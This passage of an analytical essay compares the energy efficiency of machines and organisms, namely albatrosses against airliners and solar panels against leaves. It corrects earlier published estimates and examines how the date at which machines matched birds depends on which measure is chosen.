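That matches the 747's score to two decimal places. The exact match is luck, but the scores are roughly equal because a jet engine is about as efficient as muscle and the 747 and the albatross glide about equally well. The albatross's lead in the study seems to come almost entirely from energy that the study didn't count.

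Machines can benefit from the same rule. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) gives a solar-powered drone a score of 111.7 kg·m/J, about fifty times the albatross's. The calculation divides the 56,000 km the drone flew in 26 days by the energy in one full battery. But according to Airbus' *High-altitude flight powered by the sun*, the drone runs entirely on sunlight and recharges its battery to fly at night. Counting one full charge for each of the 26 days would cut the score to 4.3, and counting the power that went straight from the panels to the motors would cut it further. Leaving out sunlight altogether would make the drone's efficiency infinite.

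Either counting or excluding wind energy is defensible, as long as the same rule applies to the machine and the animal. Food energy alone is enough to work out how much squid an albatross must catch. To judge how well evolution designs fliers, it would be better to count all the energy or to compare the fliers in still air.

A limit shared by the machine and the organism cancels out of the efficiency gap. It is still useful for catching mistakes like the ones above and for showing how much room for improvement is left. MacKay thought the shape of airliners could be improved very little. He cites estimates that smoothing the airflow over the wings would cut energy use by 7.5% and blending the wings into the body would cut it by 9%, which is less than 0.05 OOM each. Most of the 747's shortfall is in its engines, and no heat engine can be perfectly efficient.

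When a machine and an organism face different limits, an analyst can also compare how close each comes to its own. *Seabird trajectories map onto a reduced optimal-control bound for dynamic soaring* does this for birds that use the wind. It compares their travel speed, and the effort suggested by their body movements, with a theoretical bound for soaring flight. Albatrosses come closest to the bound, followed by shearwaters. Oystercatchers, which don't soar, are far from it.

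It is hard to decide what to treat as fixed when judging how close a plane is to perfect efficiency. A lift-to-drag ratio of 20 is typical of airliners and albatrosses, but competition gliders do much better with long thin wings. An analyst will find that planes are close to perfect only if their shape is taken as given.

### Counting only the payload

Airliners fly to carry passengers or freight, so arguably only that mass should count. Radtke (2008), in *The Energetic Performance of Vehicles*, compared vehicles this way. A full 747-8 passenger plane achieves 0.099 kg·m/J, and freight versions of the 747 achieve 0.26 to 0.31. Empty seats lower the figure, and the average for US airliners in 2006 was only 0.054. All these figures are well below the 0.61 for a 747-400 when the plane's own mass is included.

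Payload is harder to define for an albatross, which has no passengers. If its whole body counts, on the grounds that the bird's job is to transport itself, its lead over a full passenger 747 grows from 0.6 to 1.3 OOM. But albatrosses also carry food to their chicks. If food made up a tenth of the bird's weight and only food counted, its score would fall to 0.22 kg·m/J, slightly worse than a freight 747. The Spirit of Butt's Farm, which carried only its own fuel and equipment across the Atlantic, would score zero if only cargo counted.

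Payload is the right mass to use when comparing two ways to make a delivery. In any other comparison, the result depends on how someone chose to load the flier as well as on how good the flier is.

### The price of speed

Neither measure in the study accounts for speed, although a 747 flies about twenty times as fast as an albatross. Going faster usually takes more energy. In Radtke's figures, a touring cyclist achieves 1.67 kg·m/J at 12 miles per hour but only 0.69 at 20, so increasing speed by two-thirds cuts efficiency by more than half.

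The classic study of this trade is "What Price Speed?" (1950), by the engineers Giuseppe Gabrielli and Theodore von Kármán. They took ships, trains, cars, aircraft and other vehicles, and divided each one's maximum power by its weight times its maximum speed. The result is a mechanical cost of transport. When they plotted it against speed, they found that no vehicle travelling alone fell below a straight line:

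lowest cost of transport = 0.000175 × speed in miles per hour

They used the total weight of each vehicle only because, as Radtke reports, they had no exact information on useful loads. Later authors replaced total weight with payload, and engine power with fuel. The line summarized what engineers had built by 1950, and it has since moved. In Ingenia's *What Price Speed*, researchers at Imperial College London redrew the chart in 2005 and found that the best vehicles on land, at sea and in the air had all passed it, including a long-range 747. Concorde fell well short of it.

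An albatross does badly by this standard. At 70 km/h (43 miles per hour), the line allows a cost of transport of 0.0076, but a bird with a lift-to-drag ratio of 20 needs 0.05, nearly seven times as much. The comparison is rather unfair because water or rails hold up ships and trains, while a flier spends half its work on staying in the air.

The albatross and the jet have to be compared at different speeds because no single speed suits both. In MacKay's model the best speed rises with weight and falls with wing area and air density, which gives about 14 m/s for an albatross near the sea and 220 m/s for a fully laden 747 at cruising height. At 14 m/s near the ground, the 747 would need about 6.5 million newtons of thrust to stay up, more than six times what its four engines can produce. The albatross at 220 m/s would face drag of about three times its weight and need 57 kW to overcome it.

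An analyst can let each flier travel at its own best speed, as AI Impacts in effect did, or can count speed as part of the performance, as Radtke does by multiplying efficiency by speed. With total mass, the albatross scores 2.2 × 12 ≈ 26 seconds (the units reduce to time) and the 747, at 250 m/s, scores about 150 seconds. The 747 is now ahead by 0.8 OOM. But multiplying by speed makes halving the journey time worth exactly twice the fuel. That may be about right for business travellers, but it is hard to say how much extra energy a faster journey is worth to an albatross.

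### Power per kilogram

Power per kilogram is the rate at which an engine or a muscle can do work, divided by its own mass. It is a kind of efficiency with mass as the input, but it does not measure fuel use, so a light, powerful motor can still waste most of the energy it gets.

*Ethorobotic rats for rodent behavioral research* gives a case in which the machine is ahead by mass but the animal is ahead by energy. Mammalian muscle delivers around 200 W/kg and a good hobby servo motor about 700 W/kg, which puts the motor ahead by 0.5 OOM. But a rat running as hard as it can uses about 7 W, while robot rats use 13.4 W on average and move more slowly, so the animal is ahead on energy by at least 0.3 OOM.

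For early aircraft, power per kilogram mattered more than fuel efficiency, because a plane can fly with a wasteful engine, though not as far, but can't take off if its engine is too heavy. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* treats power-to-weight ratio as the key variable for predicting when people would fly, and notes that the Wright Flyer's motor was close to bird muscle on this measure. The plane was still 1.7 orders of magnitude less efficient than an albatross at turning energy into travel, so someone in 1900 who expected powered flight only once engineers had matched birds on energy would have failed to predict the aeroplane.

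### Choosing a measure

The measures capture different things, and their results for the albatross and the 747 are nearly six orders of magnitude apart. A positive gap means the albatross is more efficient. None of the rows include the resources needed to build the plane or grow the bird.

| Question | Measure | Gap (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| How far can a flier of any size get on a fixed amount of energy? | Distance / energy | 5.1 |
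| How well does it turn its own fuel into travel? | Total mass × distance / energy | 0.6 |
| How well would it do without help from the wind? | The same, with the albatross flapping | 0.0 |
| How much fuel does a delivery take? | Payload × distance / energy | −0.1 to 1.3 |
| What if time matters as much as fuel? | Total mass × distance × speed / energy | −0.8 |

Distance per unit of energy makes sense if size is irrelevant to the job, such as getting a tiny sensor across a continent. Even then, the comparison should use small machines. Engineers have built flying machines that weigh a few grams, and any of these would be fairer to compare with a butterfly than a jumbo jet would. *Habitat‐Specific Design Strategies for Untethered Soft Robots* describes one that weighs 4.21 g and flies on natural sunlight.

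When the machine and the organism weigh the same, the two AI Impacts measures give the same gap, because the mass cancels. The albatross and the model plane are within a factor of three in weight, and their gap is 0.9 OOM on distance per unit of energy and 1.3 OOM on transport efficiency. ScienceBlog reported an experiment with a closer match in size. David Lentink and his colleagues spun hummingbird wings like helicopter blades and compared them with the blades of a military microhelicopter about the size of a hummingbird. The blades did as well as the wings of an average hummingbird species. The best wings, from Anna's hummingbird, were 27% more efficient, a gap of 0.1 OOM. The experiment did not include the muscles or the motor.

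## Counting the cost of building as well as running

The comparisons of fliers left out the resources needed to build a 747 or raise an albatross. Building matters much more for solar panels and plants. Both run on free sunlight, so making them takes almost all the resources they require.

### Where to draw the boundary

An analyst can count only the energy a device uses while it works. A wider boundary also includes the energy used to make the device or grow the organ. A still wider one includes the energy lost in supplying that energy, such as the heat a power station wastes while generating electricity for the factory. The widest boundary includes research and development, which for an organism would mean evolution.

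To combine building with running, the analyst spreads the building cost over the device's working life:

average input = running power + building energy / lifetime

A gap in building energy can't simply be added to a gap in running efficiency. Christiano put the price of a dialysis machine at $1,000 per patient, which he converted to 20,000 kWh, against about 0.2 kWh to grow a kidney, a gap of 5 OOM. If the machine lasts ten years, building it adds about 228 W to its average draw of 170 W. Growing the kidneys adds less than a thousandth of a watt to the 6.2 W they use. The total gap is log₁₀ (398 / 6.2) ≈ 1.8 OOM, compared with 1.4 for running alone, so the 5 OOM gap in building energy adds only 0.4.

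### Christiano's four results for solar power

Christiano compared panels with plants in four ways:

| Measure | Panels | Plants | Panels' standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion of sunlight | No figure | No figure | About 1 OOM better |
| Mass per area | 40 pounds for "10 square meters" | 20–50 g/m² | About 50 times heavier |
| Payback time | 4,000 days | Half a day | About 4 OOM worse |
| Energy to make 10 m² | 40,000 kWh | 0.01 kWh | About 6 OOM worse |

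The results for one pair of technologies span seven orders of magnitude. Some of that spread is real, because the rows measure different things, but some comes from arithmetic errors.

### Redoing the arithmetic

The panel Christiano describes has 60 cells, each 156 mm square. He seems to have misread the dimensions, because the cells cover

60 × 0.156² ≈ 1.5 m²

and not 10. A 40-pound (18 kg) panel therefore weighs about 12 kg per square metre. At 35 g/m² for the leaf, the middle of Christiano's range, the panel is about 350 times heavier, a gap of 2.5 OOM where his area gave 1.7. But botanists usually report leaf mass dry, and his figure looks like a dry one. If a living leaf is 80% water, it weighs five times as much and the panel is only about 70 times heavier. "About 50 times" was a good estimate after all, though only because two errors nearly cancelled.

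The misread area doesn't affect Christiano's manufacturing estimate, which assumes that 10 m² of panels produce 2 kW. That assumption is realistic. *An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems* (Smith, Sekar and colleagues, 2024) models a 1.99 m² panel that produces 405 W, or about 2 kW per 10 m².

That estimate goes wrong on the mass and energy content of the leaves. Christiano gave 10 m² of leaves a mass of 40 g, but by his own figure they should weigh 200 to 500 g. He then used 0.2 kcal per gram, the energy content of fresh spinach, which is mostly water. That is far too low for dry leaf.

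Villar, Olmo and colleagues (2021), in *Applying the economic concept of profitability to leaves*, use a better method. They calculate the sugar a plant needs to build a leaf, including the sugar it burns along the way:

glucose (g/m²) = 1.60 × dry leaf mass (g/m²) − 8.0

Building a leaf of 35 g/m² takes 48 g of glucose per square metre. Glucose holds about 15.6 kJ per gram, so building 10 m² of leaves takes about 2.1 kWh, more than 200 times Christiano's figure. The table applies each correction in turn. The last two rows use a measured value for the energy needed to make the panels, explained below, and assumed lifetimes of 30 years for a panel and three months for a leaf.

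| Cumulative change | Panels, 10 m² | Leaves, 10 m² | Gap (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's figures | 40,000 kWh | 0.01 kWh | 6.6 |
| Leaf mass from his own range | 40,000 kWh | 0.08 kWh | 5.7 |
| Leaf cost from dry mass | 40,000 kWh | 2.1 kWh | 4.3 |
| Measured energy instead of price | 6,800 kWh | 2.1 kWh | 3.5 |
| Cost per year of service | 230 kWh | 8 kWh | 1.4 |

Christiano noticed that his manufacturing figures implied that a plant recovers the energy used to build it in about a minute, while the fastest plants he knew of took half a day to double. The corrected figure for building leaves removes most of that conflict. Ten square metres of leaf in full sun receive about 10 kW, and a fast-growing plant stores around 4% of it, or 0.4 kW. Recovering the 2.1 kWh used to build the leaves then takes about five hours of full sun, which is roughly a day's worth.

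### What a price contains besides energy

Christiano rarely had figures for the energy used to make a machine, so he estimated it by dividing the machine's price by $0.05 per kWh. For solar power he started from $1 per watt of installed capacity. At $0.05 per kWh, a dollar buys 20 kWh, which one watt of panel takes 20,000 hours of full sun to produce, or 4,000 days at five hours of full sun a day.

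The method treats every dollar as spending on energy. But a price also covers wages, rent, interest, taxes, transport, research and profit, and the price of a solar installation includes the installers' labor. Christiano knew that energy usually accounts for a minority of spending. He thought the conversion might favor evolution by up to roughly an order of magnitude, and he doubted that energy was a coherent common unit when the relative prices of inputs differ so much between factories and bodies.

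He also cut the price of the dialysis machine by about an order of magnitude, partly to remove licensing and intellectual property costs. He thought research costs should be excluded too, and estimated that they might raise the cost of a graphics processor by a factor of three. He made no such adjustment for solar panels.

The larger problem is that the comparison uses a price for the machine but counts only energy for the plant, treating its water, minerals and land as free. Suppose that leaves also had to be bought, and that spinach costs $5 a kilogram. If spinach is nine-tenths water, 350 g of dry leaf is 3.5 kg of fresh spinach and costs $17.50, or 350 kWh at Christiano's rate. The gap falls from 6.6 to 2.1 OOM. A grocery price is too rough to rely on, but this calculation uses the same method on both sides, which the original doesn't.

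Prices can also change without any change in energy use. According to *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026), the price of solar modules falls by about 26.7% each time cumulative production doubles. Seven or eight doublings would cut a gap measured in price by a factor of about ten, even if factories used as much energy per module as before.

Money is the right unit for deciding what to buy. When comparing energy efficiency, however, a price gives at best an upper limit on the energy used, and the actual amount may be far lower.

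### Measured payback time

Solar panels are one of the few technologies for which nobody has to guess from the price. Smith and colleagues, at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, added up the energy needed for a large solar farm, from digging the silica sand to dismantling the site after 30 years. Their total includes the panels, the motorised mounts that turn them towards the sun, inverters, transformers, installation and repairs. The usual formula for payback time is

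payback time = life-cycle energy / (yearly electricity / grid efficiency − yearly energy for upkeep)

Smith and colleagues used a graph to find the point where the solar farm's accumulated output exceeds the energy used over its life cycle. For average imported panels in Kansas, that takes 0.6 years, or 219 days. Across their cases, the time ranges from 0.5 years for panels in Phoenix to 1.2 years for panels made in the regions with the dirtiest electricity and installed in Seattle.

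Other estimates are a little longer. Philipps and Warmuth give about one year, depending on location. *Environmental life cycle assessment of electricity from PV systems* (Frischknecht, 2022) gives 1.2 years for single-crystal silicon on a European roof, counting only non-renewable energy. Using either estimate would add 0.2 to 0.3 orders of magnitude to the gaps below.

Replacing Christiano's 4,000 days with the 219-day payback time removes 1.3 orders of magnitude. Part of that change comes from dividing the panels' output by grid efficiency, rather than from the panels themselves. Grid efficiency is the share of the energy in fuel and other sources that reaches customers as electricity, and in Kansas it was 32.3%. The division credits each kilowatt-hour from a panel with the 3.1 kWh of primary energy that the grid would otherwise have used. Without this credit, the payback time would be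 about 680 days.

With the credit, payback time depends partly on the grid. Smith and colleagues note that the same panel has a longer payback time as the grid becomes more efficient. The effect is much stronger for carbon. A solar farm offsets its emissions in less than a year in Phoenix but can take almost 20 years in Seattle, mainly because Seattle already gets much of its electricity from dams.

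The same figures give the energy cost of 10 m² of panels used in the table above. At five hours of full sun a day, 2 kW of panels produce 3,650 kWh a year, so

0.6 × 3,650 / 0.323 ≈ 6,800 kWh

At $0.05 per kWh, that energy would cost $340, about a sixth of the $2,000 that Christiano assumed for the whole installation.

A narrower boundary would give a much lower figure. Stucki (2026), in *Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems*, lists 16.6 to 19.9 kWh of electricity per square metre for turning silicon wafers into cells. Counting only that electricity would miss around nine-tenths of the energy needed to make a panel, even after including the fuel used to generate it. The rest goes into other steps, such as purifying the silicon and making the glass, metal and mounts.

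Measured inventories have biases as well. *Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems* (Götz, Deuber and colleagues, 2026) combines assessments that manufacturers submitted in bids for French solar contracts, covering products from 83 factories. Because the French government scores bids partly on carbon, the sample probably favours cleaner factories. But manufacturing improves so quickly that some of the data may already overstate the environmental impact of the best panels on sale.

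### How long a plant takes to repay its cost

Christiano's estimate of half a day for the plant was also too short, at least for flowering plants. The fastest-growing one known, the duckweed *Wolffia microscopica*, doubles in 29.3 hours, though some single-celled algae are faster.

Doubling time is also shorter than payback time. A panel's output stays the same while it repays its cost, but a duckweed's new growth starts collecting light at once and speeds up the rest. To compare the two, the doubling time has to be divided by the natural logarithm of 2:

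payback time = 29.3 hours / 0.693 ≈ 42 hours, or 1.8 days

Most leaves have far longer payback times. According to *Why does Daphne pseudomezereum drop its leaves in the summer?*, the average is 46 days for deciduous leaves (range 13 to 112) and 219 days for evergreen leaves (range 92 to 427). The evergreen average happens to equal the solar farm's payback time.

| Panels | Plants | Gap (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
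| 4,000 days, from price | Half a day, Christiano's figure | 3.9 |
| 219 days, measured | Half a day, Christiano's figure | 2.6 |
| 219 days, measured | 1.8 days, duckweed | 2.1 |
| 219 days, measured | 46 days, deciduous leaf | 0.7 |
| 219 days, measured | 219 days, evergreen leaf | 0.0 |

The choice of reference organism therefore matters more than replacing the price with a measurement. Duckweed suits the question of how quickly the best plant can recover what went into building it, but it is specialised for rapid growth, while an evergreen leaf is built to last. Evergreen leaves take more to build, which *Beyond leaf mass per area* attributes to the extra structural material in each square metre. The plant can recover that outlay over several years.

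Payback time leaves out everything produced after payback. It takes about 1.5 g of glucose to build each gram of a typical leaf, and that gram contributes about 4 g over its life, so the leaf returns roughly three times what went into it. The solar farm in Kansas needs 0.07 units of energy over its life for every unit of electricity it produces, a return of about 14 times, even without the credit for saved fuel. The panels' lifetime return is higher by about 0.7 orders of magnitude, mostly because they last for decades. A species or an industry that has to grow by reinvesting its own output needs a short payback time. Lifetime return is the better measure if the aim is to get the most energy from each unit invested and there is no hurry.

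### Comparing fuel with electricity

So far the comparison has been between electricity from panels and sugar from plants. Electricity is ready to use but must be used at once or stored, while sugar is energy the plant has already stored. Blankenship, Tiede and Barber (2011), in *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement*, made the two comparable by assuming that the panels power an electrolyser, which splits water to make hydrogen. Both systems then turn sunlight into fuel, and they store nearly the same energy per electron moved, 1.23 electronvolts for splitting water and 1.24 for photosynthesis.

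They took a panel that converts 18% of sunlight at its peak, allowed 95% of that as a yearly average, and assumed an 80% efficient electrolyser:

0.18 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 14%

If the panels' voltage doesn't suit the electrolyser, another 20 to 30% of the output is lost, which leaves an efficiency of 10 to 11%. The figure for plants is the energy in a year's harvestable growth divided by the sunlight that fell on the same area.

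Panels have improved since then. Philipps and Warmuth put commercial silicon modules at just under 25%, and the same calculation then gives 13 to 19%:

| System | Sunlight converted |
|---|---|
| Crops, over a year | Up to 1% |
| Microalgae in bioreactors, over a year | 3% |
| Crops, during fastest growth | 3.5–4.3% |
| Microalgae, short-term | 5–7% |
| Panels and electrolyser, 2011 | 10–14% |
| Panels and electrolyser, 2026 | 13–19% |
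| Panels alone, 2026 | 24% |

Against crops over a year, the gap in conversion efficiency is −1.0 to −1.1 OOM with the 2011 panels and −1.1 to −1.3 with current ones. Christiano's "1 better" fits these figures well. In bursts of fast growth, though, plants came within a factor of two or three of the 2011 system. The best panels are further ahead. Fraunhofer ISE (2026), a German solar research institute, reported a 34.2% efficient module, which with a well-matched electrolyser would convert about 26% of the incoming solar energy to fuel.

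Blankenship and colleagues think plants have not been strongly selected for efficient photosynthesis. Natural selection favors reproduction, and a leaf that absorbs more light than it can use still shades its competitors. In full sun, leaves may have to discard up to 80% of the energy they absorb. Breeders have selected crops for the parts people harvest rather than for overall photosynthetic efficiency.

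The comparison must also specify which land counts. Panels cover only about a third of the land inside the fence of Smith and colleagues' solar farm, so panels that convert 24% of the light that hits them convert about 8% of the light that falls on the land. Plants lose more when the comparison includes conversion to a usable fuel. The University of Michigan Center for Sustainable Systems (2026) reports that solar panels need 3.2% of the land that corn ethanol needs for the same energy, which puts the panels ahead by 1.5 orders of magnitude.

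Matching the outputs also changes the payback time. Without the credit for saved fuel, the solar farm takes about 680 days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. An 80% efficient electrolyser raises that to about 850 days, before counting the energy needed to build the electrolyser. The gap with duckweed is then 2.7 OOM instead of 2.1. This falls within Christiano's general range of 2 to 3, although he was describing operation rather than payback.

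### Applying one boundary to both sides

The right boundary depends on what the comparison is for. Operation alone is enough for estimating a machine's power bill. Manufacture has to be included if the question is whether the machine is worth building or how fast its makers can expand. Once chosen, the boundary should take in corresponding parts on each side:

| Boundary | Plant | Solar power |
|---|---|---|
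| Collector | Leaf | Panel |
| Collector and supports | Leaf, twig, stem and root | Panel, mount, cables and inverter |
| System that can replace itself | Whole plant, including reproduction | Solar farm and the factories behind it |

By this test, comparing a leaf's payback time of 46 days with a solar farm's 219 is unfair to the solar farm, because the farm's figure includes mounts and inverters while the leaf's covers only the leaf. Villar and colleagues note that leaves must make up for what went into building them and some of what went into stems and roots, with enough left over for defence and reproduction. If leaves make up a third of a plant's mass and the rest takes as much to build per gram, the payback time triples to 138 days and the gap shrinks from 0.7 to 0.2 orders of magnitude.

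It is harder to decide how much of a tree trunk to attribute to one summer's leaves. Zahnd, Zehnder and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Relative Carbon Costs for Construction and Storage*, avoid the problem by leaving out older wood and roots. Working from a crane above a Swiss forest, they calculated how long branches of nine tree species take to recover the carbon in their leaves, and then in their leaves and new twigs together. They counted only the carbon that ends up in the tissue, not the sugar burned to build it, so their construction figures are somewhat too low for comparison with a full life-cycle assessment of panels.

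If we count the factory among the resources needed to make a solar panel, we should also count a leaf's share of the plant's reproduction, since a panel factory does for panels roughly what seeds and buds do for plants. This is easy with duckweed, which reproduces by budding. Its doubling time already includes the growth of a complete new plant, so no one has to divide the resources between organs.

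Raw materials and upstream energy need the same treatment. Christiano suggested comparing total costs when the subject is a finished product, such as a solar cell, and leaving materials out on both sides when the subject is the manufacturing process. If a solar panel's total includes the electricity used by its factory, a plant's total should include fertiliser made with natural gas. Wild plants need no fertiliser, but crops do, and duckweed needs a steady supply of nutrients to grow at its record pace.

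The comparison should also count research and development for both the machine and the organism, or for neither. Each unit's share depends on how many units are made. The evolutionary trial and error that produced a working leaf is spread over every leaf that has ever grown, so the share per leaf is practically zero. A mature solar industry can spread its research over billions of panels, but the first machine of a new kind has to account for nearly all of the research behind it.

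## Fixing the moment of parity

New kinds of machines usually improve fast. By AI Impacts' central estimates, a 747-400 carries each kilogram about 15 times as far per joule as the Wright Flyer did, narrowing the efficiency gap by 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) in 85 years. An analyst who wants to know how efficient machines were when they matched birds therefore needs a date, and "matched birds" is too vague to determine one.

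Machines passed birds on speed, altitude and range in different decades, so the analyst has to specify a capability. The date of parity also depends on which bird is the standard and how broadly the task is defined. "Staying in the air" includes balloons, but "staying in the air on the fuel aboard at take-off" excludes solar aircraft. The analyst also has to decide whether one successful attempt is enough, or whether the machine must be reliable or affordable.

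### When machines passed birds

| Capability | Animal's record | First machine to pass it | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | Harpy eagle, about 7 kg | Wright Flyer, carrying its pilot | 1903 |
| Level speed | Common swift, about 112 km/h | French racing monoplanes | 1911 |
| Altitude | Rüppell's vulture, about 11,300 m | Record-setting aeroplanes | 1920s |
| Non-stop range | Bar-tailed godwit, 13,560 km | US Navy Lockheed Neptune, 18,083 km | 1946 |
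| Endurance without refuelling | Bar-tailed godwit, 11 days | Zephyr 7, over 14 days, if sunlight is allowed; otherwise no aeroplane | 2010 |
| Endurance with feeding on the way | Common swift, 10 months | No aeroplane; the best is 67 days | None |
| Perching and manoeuvring | No agreed measure | No machine across the whole range | None |

The Flyer comes first only because it carried a man. Its longest flight on 17 December 1903 covered 260 metres in 59 seconds, and a pigeon can fly farther and faster. The Flyer leads on payload only if payload is measured in kilograms rather than as a fraction of the carrier's weight. A harpy eagle can lift more than three-quarters of its own weight, whereas the Flyer's pilot weighed about a quarter as much as the empty machine.

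The best load-carrier relative to body weight may be a migrating bird. *Extreme Endurance Migration* (Hedenström, 2010) uses a figure for godwits of 1.21 g of fuel per gram of the rest of the bird. A 747-400 at its maximum weight carries 1.16 times its empty weight in fuel and cargo. Charles Lindbergh's Spirit of St. Louis carried about 1.4 times its empty weight in 1927, so measuring by relative load moves the date of parity from 1903 to the 1920s.

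Some free-tailed bats appear to reach 160 km/h in level flight, a competing claim to the animal speed record. If they do, machines passed the fastest animal in February 1912, when Jules Védrines flew a Deperdussin monoplane at 161 km/h. The animal altitude record is based on a single vulture that collided with an airliner over Ivory Coast in 1973.

The godwit's record is better documented. According to USGS's *Juvenile bar-tailed godwit "B6" Sets World Record*, the bird was four months old and carried a 5-gram satellite transmitter. It left Alaska on 13 October 2022 and reached Tasmania on 24 October. Guinness World Records' *Longest non-stop migration by a bird* gives the flight time as 11 days and one hour, without food or rest. The first aircraft to fly farther in one direction was a Neptune, which went from Perth in Australia to Columbus, Ohio. If laps of a circuit count as range, a Japanese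 Ki-77 exceeded the godwit's distance two years earlier.

In 1946, though, nobody knew how far godwits could fly. Hedenström recalls that in the middle of the century many ornithologists doubted that small birds could cross 860 km of the Gulf of Mexico. Later evidence, often circumstantial, raised the longest known flights to about 5,000 km. *Extreme endurance flights by landbirds crossing the Pacific Ocean* then reported on nine satellite-tagged godwits, one of which flew 11,680 km to New Zealand in 8.1 days. Aeroplanes reached parity with the old limit of 5,000 km in the 1920s, so better tracking of birds has moved the date of parity about twenty years later.

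The moment of parity could move again, because an animal's record is only the best performance among the few individuals anyone has followed, and following them can slow them down. Two of the nine godwits wore external transmitters, and neither reached New Zealand. Hedenström presumed that the extra drag was the reason. The godwit B6 stayed up for 265 hours, whereas *Actogram analysis of free-flying migratory birds* describes flights of 200 to 225 hours as very close to the limit for birds that flap continuously.

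Swifts stay in the air far longer than godwits, but they catch insects as they fly, so the fair comparison is with an aeroplane that can refuel in the air or run on solar power. Hedenström, Norevik and colleagues (2016), in *Annual 10-Month Aerial Life Phase in the Common Swift Apus apus*, attached loggers to swifts to find out whether the birds ever landed outside the breeding season. Lund University reports that they followed 13 birds, some for two consecutive years. Most landed only rarely, and three did not land at all in ten months, according to Audubon.

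The solar-powered Zephyr is the best of these. AVweb's *Zephyr Breaks Endurance Record* reports flights of over 14 days by a prototype in 2010 and almost 26 days by the first production model in 2018. AALTO (2025), the Airbus subsidiary that makes it, reported a flight of 67 days, 6 hours and 52 minutes that ended on 28 April 2025. That flight broke a record that had stood for 65 years (Osborne, *Zephyr Claims Flight Endurance Record After 67-Day Sortie*), set by two men in a Cessna refuelled from a moving truck. The swift's ten months in the air are still more than four times as long.

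The godwit seems to stay in the air longer on stored fuel alone than any aeroplane. The closest aeroplane is probably Voyager, which took nine days to fly round the world without refuelling in 1986.

Manoeuvring has no row of numbers because nobody has good figures for it. Tracking devices record the turns a bird chose to make, which may be much gentler than the turns it could make. Drones can land on branches in demonstrations, and some turn more sharply than any large aircraft, but no machine combines a bird's abilities. BIRD Lab, a research group at the University of California, Davis, still describes many desirable traits of bird flight as beyond current aircraft design.

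### Drawing the task and setting the bar

In its study of flight, AI Impacts also considered other tasks, including hovering, turning, taking off and landing. It noted that an analyst could restrict the comparison to flapping wings or open it to craft that are lighter than air. Either change would alter the results in the endurance rows. Balloons have stayed up for more than ten months, so machines have already outlasted the swift if balloons count. Sceye (2026) reports that its airship spent 30 days on a round trip of nearly 30,000 km between the United States and Japan, which beats the godwit on both distance and time. No machine with flapping wings comes close to either bird.

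A task can also be a bundle of smaller tasks. If a machine has to equal birds on everything in the table, parity hasn't happened yet and will happen only when engineers solve the hardest item. The same is true of an AI system that has to do everything a person can. Bundles therefore push the date of parity later, and the machine that qualifies will have had decades of refinement on the easy items. Its efficiency may be a poor guide to how efficient a new technology is when it starts out.

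The moment of parity depends just as much on what counts as success. The Zephyr drone has flown for more than two months twice, in 2022 and 2025, and AALTO lost the aircraft both times. Aerospace America reports that the first hit severe turbulence while descending after 64 days, and the second ditched in the Indian Ocean. Zephyr has a 25-metre wingspan but weighs only about 70 kg. It flies well in the thin, calm air of the stratosphere but badly in the weather below. AALTO wants flights of 200 days for its commercial services.

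A godwit's migration is useful only if the bird arrives alive, so a machine should probably have to land intact before it counts as the bird's equal. Zephyr's 26-day flight in 2018 ended in a successful landing, so it beats the godwit's 11 days even by this stricter standard, but the two-month flights don't count.

The Wright Flyer of 1903 demonstrated that an aeroplane could carry a person. The Wright Model B of 1910 was the first aeroplane the brothers built in quantity, and customers could buy one. Flying became cheap enough for ordinary travellers in the age of large jets such as the 747-400. By AI Impacts' figures, the gap with the albatross is 1.7 orders of magnitude for the Flyer, 1.5 for the Model B and 0.6 for the 747-400.

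Which of these dates to use depends on the question. A general who wants to know when an enemy might first fly over a fortress should use the date of the demonstration, and a railway company worried about losing passengers should use the date when air tickets became cheap.

### The gap at successive dates

Here are five of AI Impacts' aircraft in order of first flight, with their mean transport efficiencies. For comparison, the albatross achieves 2.2 kg·m/J and the monarch butterfly 0.21 kg·m/J. Figures in brackets are efficiency gaps in orders of magnitude.

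| Aircraft | First flight | kg·m/J | Against the albatross | Against the monarch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright Flyer | 1903 | 0.042 | 52 times worse (1.7) | 5 times worse (0.7) |
| Wright Model B | 1910 | 0.078 | 28 times worse (1.5) | 2.7 times worse (0.4) |
| Vickers Vimy | 1917 | 0.17 | 13 times worse (1.1) | 1.2 times worse (0.1) |
| P-51 Mustang | 1940 | 0.38 | 6 times worse (0.8) | 1.8 times better (−0.3) |
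| Boeing 747-400 | 1988 | 0.61 | 3.6 times worse (0.6) | 2.9 times better (−0.5) |

The gap closed by 0.6 OOM in the 14 years from the Flyer to the Vimy, and by slightly less in the 71 years from the Vimy to the 747-400. So an analyst who dates parity ten years too late makes a large error if the technology is new, but hardly any if it is old.

The choice of animal shifts the whole column by 1.0 OOM. Aeroplanes became more efficient than the monarch somewhere between the Vimy and the Mustang. They have never matched the albatross, although most or all of its remaining lead comes from energy it takes from the wind. If we allow for the headwind it flew into, the Flyer might have been about 1.2 OOM behind the albatross.

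The table gives the efficiency of some well-known aeroplanes at known dates, which is useful for seeing how much the date matters, but it doesn't give the gap at parity. AI Impacts didn't choose any of these aircraft for being the first to equal an albatross or a butterfly in some respect. The Mustang was a fighter built for speed, and the Flyer couldn't fly nearly as far as either animal.

For range, it is possible to do better. Hedenström assumes that a flying bird burns a fixed share *x* of its current mass each hour. If it sets off with fuel equal to *f* times its lean mass, then

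range = (speed / *x*) × ln(1 + *f*)

The bird's transport efficiency is its speed divided by the energy it burns per kilogram of body mass per unit of time, which is *x* times the energy content of the fuel. Substituting that in gives

range = transport efficiency × energy per kg of fuel × ln(1 + *f*)

A godwit that flies 11,000 km with *f* at 1.21, on fat that holds about 39 MJ/kg, must therefore achieve

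11,000,000 / (39,000,000 × 0.79) ≈ 0.36 kg·m/J

The same formula works for the Neptune of 1946. Fuel made up roughly 60% of its take-off weight, so *f* was about 1.5, and aviation fuel holds about 44 MJ/kg:

18,083,000 / (44,000,000 × 0.92) ≈ 0.45 kg·m/J

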